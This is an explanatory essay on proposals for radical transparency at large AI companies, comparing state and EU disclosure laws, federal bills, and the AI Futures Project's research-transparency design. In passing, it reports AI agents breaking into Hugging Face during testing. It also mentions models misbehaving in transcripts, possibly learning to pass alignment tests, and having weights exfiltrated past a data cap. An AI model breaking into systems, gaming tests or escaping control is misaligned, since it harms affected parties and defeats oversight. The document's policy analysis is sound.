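# Radical transparency as a rule for large AI companies, and the problem of deciding what they should disclose

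## The companies, their public documents and the disclosure laws

Radical transparency is the proposal that the largest AI companies should, by default, show outsiders how they build, test and use their systems, and how those systems fail. No country or state requires that much. But California and the European Union require a fixed list of documents, and New York and Illinois will require similar ones from January 2027.

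A 2025 California statute, Senate Bill 53, sets disclosure rules for models such as OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra, which began its release in September 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5, which its rival Anthropic released the same month. The company must post on its website the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it handles, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. It must also summarise its own assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and state how far outside testers took part. A separate public document must describe the company's general plan for managing such risks. The statute's text is available as *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

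The public cannot examine the model, or the data behind it in any detail, and the company chooses what goes into each summary. It sends a state emergency office summaries of its assessments of the risks from its own staff's use of the model, but California exempts those summaries and all incident reports from its public records law. The statute also does not require the company to disclose how much computing went into the model, which is strange because this amount determines whether the statute applies.

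### Models, developers and documents

A model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training. Its developer feeds it a huge body of text, images or other data, and a training procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs become useful. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot enforce its safeguards. Most of the leading companies therefore keep the weights of their best models secret, though Meta and several Chinese firms have published some of theirs.

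A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The laws in California, New York and Illinois use a measurable threshold. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication, and the developer must include any later rounds of training in the total. A machine that performs a billion billion operations a second would take a little over three years to do that many.

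The amount of computing behind a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado warns that a threshold set too broadly puts unnecessary regulation on fairly benign models. A threshold can just as easily miss dangerous models, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of less computing. California's legislature seems to have expected these problems. It told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to prefer definitions that someone other than the developer can verify.

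The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year. There is no official list yet. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples, and Google, Meta and xAI are the other American companies that people usually have in mind. New York and Illinois will each have to publish a list of the large developers that register with them, and the first should appear in 2027.

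These companies publish two main kinds of document. A system card comes out with a particular model and reports its tests, its known limits and its safeguards. A safety framework covers all of a company's models and explains how the company looks for severe risks, which test results would cause concern, and how it would respond. The state laws use the terms "transparency report" and "frontier AI framework" instead, but a company can meet the transparency report requirement by putting the required facts in its system card.

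All three state laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes a chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice one at a time, however many of them it harms, and a hiring tool that discriminates.

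### From promises to statutes

Disclosure began with voluntary promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, promised the Biden White House, among other things, that they would publish a report on the safety tests and important limitations of each significant new model. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The frameworks would define the level of risk each company considered intolerable, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Neither agreement set penalties for companies that broke their promises.

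California tried a stricter approach in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety protocol before training and keep the means to shut a model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued those that fell short. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, wrote in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) that he thought it too broadly written and not properly based on risk. The association had an interest in that reading, but Newsom made much the same complaint in his veto message, objecting that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whatever people used them for.

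Newsom then turned to a group of academics and policy experts, who delivered the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes the report's strong emphasis on transparency and reporting, and suggests that it may have encouraged Senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of the vetoed bill, to try again. A month later Wiener rewrote SB 53, previously a smaller bill, around published safety plans. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that bills in New York and Michigan had also moved from liability towards transparency, partly in response to the fight over SB 1047.

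Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) finds that SB 53 adopts key elements of the expert report. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter version of the same law.

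The second attempt was probably acceptable because it asked little of companies that already published safety frameworks. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* says that much of the law codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow. The legislature similarly found that the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

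SB 53 therefore sets no level of safety that a model must reach. It names ten subjects that a large developer's framework must address, such as the security of unreleased weights and the use of outside assessors, and lets the developer decide what to promise on each. Those promises are binding, and a company that fails to follow its own framework can face a civil penalty. In 2023, by contrast, a company could quietly drop a commitment. The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise little, since a vague commitment is easier to keep than a precise one.

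Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, after lawmakers had reportedly agreed to pass her requested changes in the new year (A&O Shearman, 2025). The amendment became law on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). It repealed the original article and replaced it with a text that follows California's SB 53 closely, often word for word (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

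Illinois became the third state to enact a disclosure law for frontier AI on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. It was the first to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Other states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

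### The four laws compared

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers every provider of a general-purpose AI model and adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how providers can meet their duties under the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that summer, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

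The state rows below are based on the enacted texts, including Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the same three state laws at greater length.

| Law | Who is covered | Documents due | Who receives them | Deadlines | Penalties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500m | Safety framework; transparency report for each new model; summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Public (framework and transparency report); Office of Emergency Services (the rest) | Transparency report by release; framework changes within 30 days; incidents within 15 days | Up to $1m per violation | 1 January 2026 |
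| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | As California, plus a registration statement naming owners and contacts | Public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | As California, but incidents within 72 hours; registration renewed every two years | Up to $1m, then up to $3m per later violation; $1,000 a day for failing to register | 1 January 2027 |
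| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | As New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Public; state emergency management agency; attorney general | As New York, but registration renewed yearly; audit report published within 30 days of receipt | As New York | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, with Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models; heavier duties above 10^25 operations | Technical documentation; public summary of training data; under the Code, a safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk | Mostly the Commission's AI Office; some to business customers and the public | Notice within two weeks of meeting the threshold; model report by release; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days under the Code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

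The European system relies mainly on disclosure to the regulator. The AI Office sees a company's safety framework and model reports, while the public is guaranteed only a summary of the training data. The American state laws require companies to publish their frameworks and system cards on a public website, but what companies report to the state, mainly about internal use and incidents, stays confidential. An EU official may therefore know much more than the public does, while a California official will often know only a little more.

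Small differences in the wording of the state laws could matter a good deal. California requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten subjects. New York requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" them, which leaves less room for generalities if the state chooses to enforce that wording. New York's new office may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements by regulation. California's emergency office has no comparable power and can write rules mainly to recognise equivalent federal standards for incident reports. Any expansion of disclosure duties without new legislation will therefore come first in New York.

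Illinois goes furthest in requiring outside checks. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor each year to judge whether it has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency duties. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted versions of whatever the company has published, and the company must post a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The audit tests only compliance, so a company that faithfully followed a weak framework could pass.

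All three state laws impose duties on smaller frontier developers but set no fine for ignoring them. A developer with a model above the computing threshold and revenue below 500 million dollars must publish the basic facts about each model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The main penalty clause in each law, however, covers only large frontier developers.

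State fines are small for the large firms. A company with annual turnover of 20 billion dollars could be fined up to 600 million dollars in the EU, but at most one million, or 0.005 per cent of that turnover, for a single violation in California. Fines for several violations can add up, and a lawsuit from an attorney general also brings bad publicity, but the fines alone are unlikely to change a launch decision.

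California has barely begun to meet its own obligations under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services is due to publish its first annual report on incidents, with the details anonymised and aggregated, in January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats the state's choices in implementing the law as important well beyond California. That seems right, since two other states have borrowed the law's language.

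### Federal law in December 2026

No federal statute requires any of these documents. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December that states are still legislating in the absence of a comprehensive national law. Federal measures so far are voluntary. An executive order at the start of June adopted a standard for frontier AI safety that Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) likens to the state model. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it commits the companies to police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

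The FRONTIER Act is the closest bill to a federal disclosure law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, about seven weeks after releasing a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the FRONTIER Act covers developers who train models above 10^26 operations, the same threshold the states use. It deals with risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and as introduced it would have stopped states from adding their own obligations in those areas.

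On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in place. According to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits where AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January, so the FRONTIER Act will most likely have to be reintroduced, possibly without its Republican sponsor.

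OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) has annotated in detail. The blueprint would write the California, New York and Illinois requirements into federal law and then bar states from going beyond them, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". It would also strengthen the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic had published an outline in July 2025, based on public safety frameworks and system cards and limited to the largest developers, and it endorsed SB 53 before the bill passed. The companies' support is probably not just strategic, but a company that already publishes these documents gives up little when the law requires its rivals to publish them too.

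Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed a frontier AI framework in the autumn. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) accepts that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, provided it replaces the state laws. He considers a patchwork of state rules costly and self-defeating.

The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress from January. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects them to press for legislation on frontier model safety, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. The administration's opposition to a Republican disclosure bill in Utah suggests why. In February the White House told the state's Senate majority leader that the bill, which had the same computing and revenue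 thresholds as California's, was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but then died in the state Senate. Its author, Doug Fiefia, has since won a seat there and plans to reintroduce it in the coming session.

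## What radical transparency means and how it differs from lesser disclosure

California's legislators, executives at Anthropic and people who want to slow AI development all call for transparency, but they mean very different things by it. Calling a company "transparent" means little without specifying what it shows, to whom, when and in how much detail. When a developer publishes a system card, it shows the public a summary of its tests on the day it releases a model. When the same developer sends California's emergency office an assessment of the risks from internal use, only a few officials see it.

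The timing and detail of a disclosure each matter. A test result published six months after a model's release does not help a hospital that had to choose a model in the first week. A company can disclose the same test by stating that "the model stayed below our danger threshold" or by publishing the full transcripts, but only the transcripts let readers check that conclusion and dispute it.

Radical transparency concerns the company that makes an AI system, unlike some neighbouring practices that go by the same name or a similar one. People often describe publishing a model's weights as openness, but the weights do not reveal what data the developer used, what its tests found or what went wrong during development. Lawyers and researchers also use "transparency" for explaining single decisions, such as why a program turned down a loan application. A company could explain every such decision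 faithfully without outsiders knowing what its next model could do. The EU's AI Act has transparency rules about labels showing that people are talking to a machine or looking at an AI-made picture. These labels do not reveal how the product's maker behaves.

### The default

Radical transparency makes openness the default. A company must show the public everything unless it can justify withholding a particular item or showing it to a narrower audience. Under a closed default, a company may keep anything secret unless a rule lists it for disclosure.

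All the present laws use a closed default. A company that publishes the items on California's list has met its duty, whatever else is in its files. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (April 2026) describes a federal bill that would direct the Federal Trade Commission to set disclosure requirements for the largest models. A regulator can add to a list faster than a legislature can, but companies would still have to disclose only what was on it. Representative Don Beyer, who has worked on the bill, said that it would give "some insight into how they're being trained and how they're being tested".

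The difference between the defaults is greatest when nobody knows in advance which facts will matter. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example from Cotra's work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For a May 2026 report on the risk that people lose control of AI systems, METR sent a questionnaire to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Every question needed an obvious link to that risk. METR could therefore ask whether any model reasoned in a form that people cannot read (all four companies said they did not use such designs), but it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they chose. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss all the material. Under an open default, the companies would have had to justify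 their refusals, instead of METR having to justify its questions.

An open default allows some secrets, and even the most far-reaching proposal keeps model weights closed. But the default needs someone other than the company to decide the exceptions. If a developer could mark any document "security-sensitive" and nobody could overrule it, an open default would soon work like a closed one.

### Anthropic's framework

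Anthropic's proposal is the most modest of four well-known ones. Its *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) mentioned two possible cut-offs for the developers it would cover: annual revenue of around 100 million dollars, or research or capital spending of around a billion dollars a year. California later set its revenue cut-off at 500 million dollars.

A covered company would write a safety framework, which Anthropic calls a Secure Development Framework. The framework would have to address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, as well as harms from misaligned models, which act on their own in ways their developers did not intend. The company would post the framework on its website, redacting sensitive information, and certify its compliance. It would also publish a system card when it deployed a model and update the card whenever it substantially revised the model.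 Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower protections could apply.

Anthropic kept the list short, arguing that test methods go out of date within months and that rigid standards would do harm. Its main addition to existing practice was that companies could no longer withdraw disclosures they now make voluntarily. Companies would certify their own compliance, though, and the accompanying outline, Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, ties the duties to deployment. If deployment means release to customers, a model used only by the company's own staff would need no system card.

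Anthropic may now want more than transparency. *Anthropic is shifting from transparency to enforcement*, an article on the secondary news site Developments Today, interprets the company's recent statements as support for making a model's release depend on a technical risk review. That interpretation calls for caution because the source is secondary. It also concerns a separate question from disclosure, since a government could license every model strictly and keep all the files secret.

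### The four measures of Kokotajlo and Ball

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, published a more demanding list nine months before Anthropic's. They disagreed about SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom had just vetoed, and wrote the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) to set out what they could both support.

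They proposed that a company should tell the public when it first sees a major new capability in a model, even if the model is still in development, without revealing how it was achieved. The federal AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could make the announcement without naming the company. Companies would also publish the goals and principles they train a model to follow, as OpenAI does in its "model spec" and Anthropic in its "constitution", so that users can tell an intended behaviour from a fault. They would publish their safety cases, the structured arguments that a system will not cause a catastrophe, with redactions where needed, so that scientists could criticise them. No regulator would have to approve the safety cases. The law would protect employees who reported violations or extreme risks, with the wording in SB 1047 as a starting point.

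The biggest change from Anthropic's list is that the public would hear about a capability before there was a product. However, a company's own safety plan would determine what counts as a major capability, so a company with a vague plan might never have anything to announce. With anonymity, people would also learn that a dangerous capability existed without knowing whose safeguards to worry about.

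The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has since taken a similar position. It wants companies to publish information about how far AI is automating their own research, and it asks Congress to require transparency about incidents, whistleblower protections, behaviour specifications and the risks of that automation. The version of these recommendations in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* generally favours disclosure to the public over disclosure to government alone.

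### Cotra's evidence transparency

These proposals all list documents. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (September 2026), writing in a personal capacity, proposes a standard instead, mainly for outside investigators such as METR. Cotra argues that they should publish as much as possible of the empirical evidence behind their conclusions, so that readers have to trust them not to lie but don't have to rely on their judgement. She also wants the companies to generate and publish much more evidence.

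Under a standard of this kind, what a report should disclose depends on its conclusions. For example, if an investigator concludes that a company's monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, the report should include the tests of the monitoring, the results and the method of analysis. Whatever supports a published judgement about risk should be public unless there is a reason to withhold it. The standard does not require the company to disclose the rest of its work.

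Cotra's example is METR's report on the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR published an appendix on its methods but not its code or the prompts it used, and she accepts that limited staff time and companies' trade secrets rule out perfect openness. Still, she thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the events about as well as she can. Whether a reader can do that is a good and demanding working test of a report's transparency. But the test lets the investigator choose the questions, so evidence that nobody looked for remains hidden.

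### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, made the most far-reaching proposal in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group wants to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040, partly by forcing AI companies to be more transparent. The proposal is part of Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues' *AI 2040 Plan A* (2026), a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down and monitor each other. The group recommends it for such a deal, and nobody has drafted it as a rule for companies today.

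The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists Kokotajlo as one of the scenario's six authors, so his name is on both this plan and the much shorter list of 2024. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, he gave total research transparency as the plan's second principle, after buying time. Cotra says this means that, to a first approximation, everyone can see what any AI researcher can see and run any experiment that any AI researcher can run.

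The design begins with two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres run finished models for customers, including chatbots, most AI agents and the models that control robots. They run only models on an approved list, accept any request, and let out only verified model output, so that the weights stay inside. Research and development (R&D) data centres handle everything needed to produce new weights, including training runs and experiments. Technology companies would still own these and operate them side by side on shared campuses. American and Chinese auditors would use their own monitoring devices to make sure that every company's machines recorded their activity.

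Those records would go into two databases. The opaque internal database holds the weights, the activations (the numbers a model computes as it works), some training data and some training-run settings. No human may read it, including the company's own staff. The transparent internal database holds everything else, such as code, prompts and the reasoning that models write out while they work. Only people physically inside the R&D centre can consult it directly.

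A third database, open to the whole world, records everything that enters or leaves an R&D centre, including each researcher's dealings with the machines and each request from the public. For instance, someone outside could have an AI read the internal records and write a short report on the state of a research field, and that report would then be public.

The design caps outgoing data at about one megabyte a second to stop the opaque material from slipping out with the rest. An auction decides who may use that capacity, and whatever a winning bidder takes out also goes into the free public database. The AI Futures Project expects this to make nearly all algorithms public immediately. But because rivals get for free what a bidder pays for, everyone has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. Companies that need their own results would probably bid anyway. Unless a government or a charity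 paid, though, nobody might bid for information that matters mainly to the public, such as how often a model misled its testers.

Anyone could also buy computing time inside an R&D centre and have the same access as a company's researchers. A university group could experiment on partly trained versions of a model, look at loss curves (graphs of how a model's errors fall during training) or have an AI carry out an analysis. Buyers would pay market prices, and frontier computing is expensive, so rival companies and well-funded institutes would use the right most.

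In principle, the openness applies to research, not to what customers type. Companies could run ordinary uses of AI without keeping the data, although full privacy would be available only on models behind the frontier. They would have to log riskier uses, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) argues that these privacy guarantees are weak, because the plan lets only a small share of the world's computing run with full privacy while governments monitor the rest. The plan's defenders replied that it would still work with a much larger private share.

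### What the data cap can and cannot protect

The cap relies on model weights taking up far more data than ideas do. These figures are simple arithmetic, not the project's own. One megabyte a second is 86.4 gigabytes a day. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which would take about 11.6 days to send using the whole channel. Ten terabytes would take about 116 days.

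| Material leaving the R&D centre | Size | Time, using the whole channel |
|---|---|---|
| Settings for a training run | 10 kilobytes | One hundredth of a second |
| A large body of code | 100 megabytes | 100 seconds |
| Weights of a small model | 100 gigabytes | About 28 hours |
| Weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | About 11.6 days |
| Weights of a very large model | 10 terabytes | About 116 days |

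The cap therefore delays the theft of a large model. A thief would have to outbid everyone else for a week and a half or more, which auditors would surely notice. Using one per cent of the channel would attract less attention, but sending one terabyte would then take more than three years. Stolen weights disguised as ordinary data would also end up in the free public copy of the database, which anyone can download, so auditors would need to spot the theft while it was happening. They would have much less time to do so with smaller models or compressed large ones.

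The cap does not protect small secrets, such as the settings that the design keeps in the opaque database or the genome of a dangerous virus, because they could be copied out in a fraction of a second. Their protection depends entirely on sorting material correctly into the two internal databases and keeping it there. The cap also does not cover the link that carries weights from the R&D centres to the inference centres, and that link must be fast because the files are so large. A thief might do better to attack the link or an inference centre.

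The cap lets algorithms become public by design, which worries some readers most. One commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* objected that newly published techniques might raise existing open-weight models to dangerous levels. Another pointed out that nobody can reverse the policy after trying it. That seems right, and it is true of the two defaults in general, since a government that starts with secrecy can switch to disclosure later but can't make published algorithms secret again.

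### Filtered transparency and algorithmic security

The AI Futures Project also worked out two designs that are more secretive. Both still separate inference centres from R&D centres, and both let the public keep using frontier models. The project considers this direct use perhaps the most important form of transparency, because people learn more from using a model than from reading a summary of its test scores.

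| Design | Who can examine the research | What may leave the R&D site | Researchers' movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Anyone | Weights, to inference centres only; nearly everything outside the opaque database, up to the cap | Free; they can work from outside |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers on site, American and Chinese auditors | Weights, to inference centres only; reports that both governments approve, partly redacted | They work on site but can go home |
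| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors on site | Weights, to inference centres only | They stay on site and cannot communicate out |

Filtered transparency covers a range. With light redaction the public would learn almost as much as under total research transparency, and with heavy redaction almost as little as under algorithmic security. Its weak point is that staff go home knowing the algorithms. Algorithmic security prevents this by confining the staff. It also forbids written reports, since someone could hide pieces of the weights in the wording of an innocent-looking document. As a result, everyone outside, including the governments that sent the auditors, has to take the auditors' word for almost everything.

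The AI Futures Project prefers total research transparency because it fears poor regulation more than it fears secret rival projects, but it does not insist on it. In *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* (2026), a reader doubted that companies and states would accept the idea, given the money at stake, and a project member answered that the plan would also work with laxer rules. Cotra likes the idea but calls it "a very tall order". It would wipe out much of the value of the leading companies' trade secrets and require the United States to give up a large part of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system built on outside auditors.

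Complete openness would not settle how to act on the information. The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes wider public knowledge of how companies train AI but objects that the plan has no procedure for deciding which practices to ban. In the scenario's example, a Chinese company makes a worrying advance, the world sees it at once, and the two countries' presidents bargain and shout until they agree. The reply was that a loose arrangement would still be better than the present one, and that better ideas were welcome. This seems fair as far as it goes, but it means that a system of control would need a way to decide what to ban as well as total research transparency.

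### Three cases

Suppose a company releases a model's weights but publishes no test results. Outsiders can test the model and study its internals, so they may learn more about it than they could from any system card. They still learn very little about the company, because they cannot see which tests it ran before release, which failures it left unfixed, or what stronger models its staff are using. The company is not radically transparent, since it disclosed one item and keeps everything else secret by default.

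People disagree about how much a model's weights reveal, and neither side has much evidence yet. In its response to Krier, the AI Futures Project argued that training code and data are far easier to audit than weights, which it called "an uninterpretable pile of numbers". It also thinks weights are easier to abuse, because stripping the safeguards from a finished model takes much less computing than training a new one from published code. A commenter answered that, given the choice today, he would take the weights, since researchers have more techniques for examining weights alone than data and code alone. One of the project's members then conceded that most of the training data would sit in the opaque database, which weakens the project's side of the comparison.

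A company could publish a 200-page system card that is accurate and meets every legal disclosure requirement, but that nobody can check. If the card reports that a model stayed below a danger threshold without showing the tasks, the number of attempts or the transcripts, readers have no way to verify the result. Cotra says that companies' present claims about the risk of losing control are mostly like this, too general and imprecise to verify or disprove. By her standard the card fails, and twenty pages with the test tasks and raw results would be more transparent. Some tasks, such as those about biological weapons, should not be public at all. For those, the company would need to explain the omission and let a qualified outsider check the result.

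A company that tells a regulator everything and the public nothing is a harder case. The regulator is an outsider and may have the power to stop a release, which no reader of a system card has. If the aim were only to prevent a particular disaster, this company might do better than the other two. It is still not radically transparent, because the public is the default audience and the company has not justified each item it withholds from them. The public also could not tell whether the regulator was doing its job.

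Many arrangements fall between telling everyone and telling one office. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Carly Tryens, writing for an institute that promotes AI audits, on secure computing enclaves where auditors can examine sensitive material. She calls this "structured transparency", a middle ground between sharing everything and sharing nothing. An enclave is compatible with disclosure by default if it holds only the exceptions, such as the full results of a weapons test whose existence and outcome are public. If it holds everything, the company is again telling only a select few. Filtered transparency would have the same result if the two governments redacted heavily, although each would at least be watching the other.

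## The argument for telling the public, premise by premise

The proposals differ widely in what they would require companies to disclose, but their supporters mostly rely on the same argument. Stated in full, it has five premises and a conclusion.

1. People outside the largest AI companies cannot at present judge how dangerous the companies' systems are.
2. The companies will not publish enough for outsiders to judge unless a law makes them.
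3. Telling the government alone would not be enough.
4. While evidence about the risks is thin, disclosure rules cost less than rules on how to design AI, and do less damage if they turn out to be mistaken.
5. Someone will use what the companies disclose.

The conclusion is that governments should require the largest AI companies to show the public, by default, how they build, test and use their systems, and how those systems fail.

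The argument assumes that AI's risks are serious enough to justify some burden to avoid them. Someone who doubts that could accept all five premises and still see no need for a law. The premises also don't establish that companies should disclose "by default". They support making companies publish something, and a well-chosen list of documents might be enough. An open default depends on the claim that nobody can write the right list in advance, which METR's trouble with its questionnaire makes plausible but doesn't prove.

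### Outsiders cannot now judge the risks

Cotra thinks the companies' safety claims are too vague to check, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Companies do publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But a reader can't tell whether a model with a good score behaves that way in general or only learned in training to pass that kind of test.

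Tests for weapons risks have a similar problem. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an independent analyst who studied the multiple-choice biology tests that OpenAI published for o1-preview, a 2024 model. The analyst could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's definition of "high risk" and doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

That last doubt is the best objection to the premise. If the companies don't know how dangerous their models are, then secrecy isn't why outsiders don't know either, and disclosure would only leave more people confused. Cotra accepts much of this. She calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent and thinks there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

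But the companies do have the material needed to judge the risks, such as training records, unreleased models and transcripts of models misbehaving. Outside scientists cannot start without it. So a weaker form of the premise holds. Outsiders cannot judge the risks, insiders can judge them only in part, and publication would help mainly by letting more people work on the problem.

Another reply is that anyone can test a released model, and independent researchers do find many faults this way. But they cannot test models that only a company's staff can use, and some of the worst problems start with those models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing, and nobody trying out the public product would have foreseen it.

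### Companies will not disclose enough unless a law requires it

The longest record of voluntary disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times. It scores companies that make foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other products can build on. A company gets one point for each of 100 items it discloses. The items cover what goes into a model, the model itself, and its use after release. For example, the researchers check whether a company reveals how much computing the final training run took, whether it publishes the code and prompts that would let others repeat its risk tests, and whether it has a public policy on protecting whistleblowers. They then send each company its scores, which it can contest.

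| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public material that the researchers collected | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that the companies wrote for the Index, including facts new to the public | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from 7 companies; the researchers' own search for the other 6 | 41 | 95 |

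Changes in method explain part of both the quick rise in these averages and their later collapse, so not all of the movement reflects changes in openness. In 2024 companies could earn points by giving the researchers information they had never published, and on average they did so for about 17 of the 100 items. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the items and demanded more useful answers, so a company that changed nothing could have lost points. Mistral, a French developer, fell from 55 to 18, but it had also written its own report in 2024 and did not do so in 2025.

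Other evidence of a retreat does not depend on how the researchers worded the items. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, published the computing, energy and carbon figures for its model in 2024 and then stopped. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4.

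However, IBM scored 95 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) without any law requiring it to. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses took the top three places, perhaps because business customers ask questions before they buy. So the market does produce some disclosure, but it seems to produce less among the companies that matter most here. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle, and the paper suggests that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to earn a high one. None of the thirteen companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a good result comes from memorization.

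The Index is a loose guide to danger. Only five of its 100 items cover the risks a company considered and its tests for them, and companies earn points for disclosing facts whether or not those facts are reassuring. A score in the thirties means that a company is generally secretive, but it doesn't prove that the company is hiding a hazard.

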